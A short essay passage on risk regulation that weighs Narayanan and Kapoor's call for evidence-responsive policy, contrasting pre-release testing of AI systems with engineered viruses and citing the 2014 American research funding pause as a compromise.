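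Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond more quickly to new evidence, which would let them delay burdensome measures until there are signs of danger. That could work for an AI system whose abilities researchers can test before its release. With an engineered virus, the first clear sign might be the outbreak itself, when it would be too late to build a factory. A temporary pause, like the American funding pause of 2014, is a compromise. It is less burdensome than a permanent ban, so a smaller risk can justify it, and researchers can use the time to check the safety estimates.
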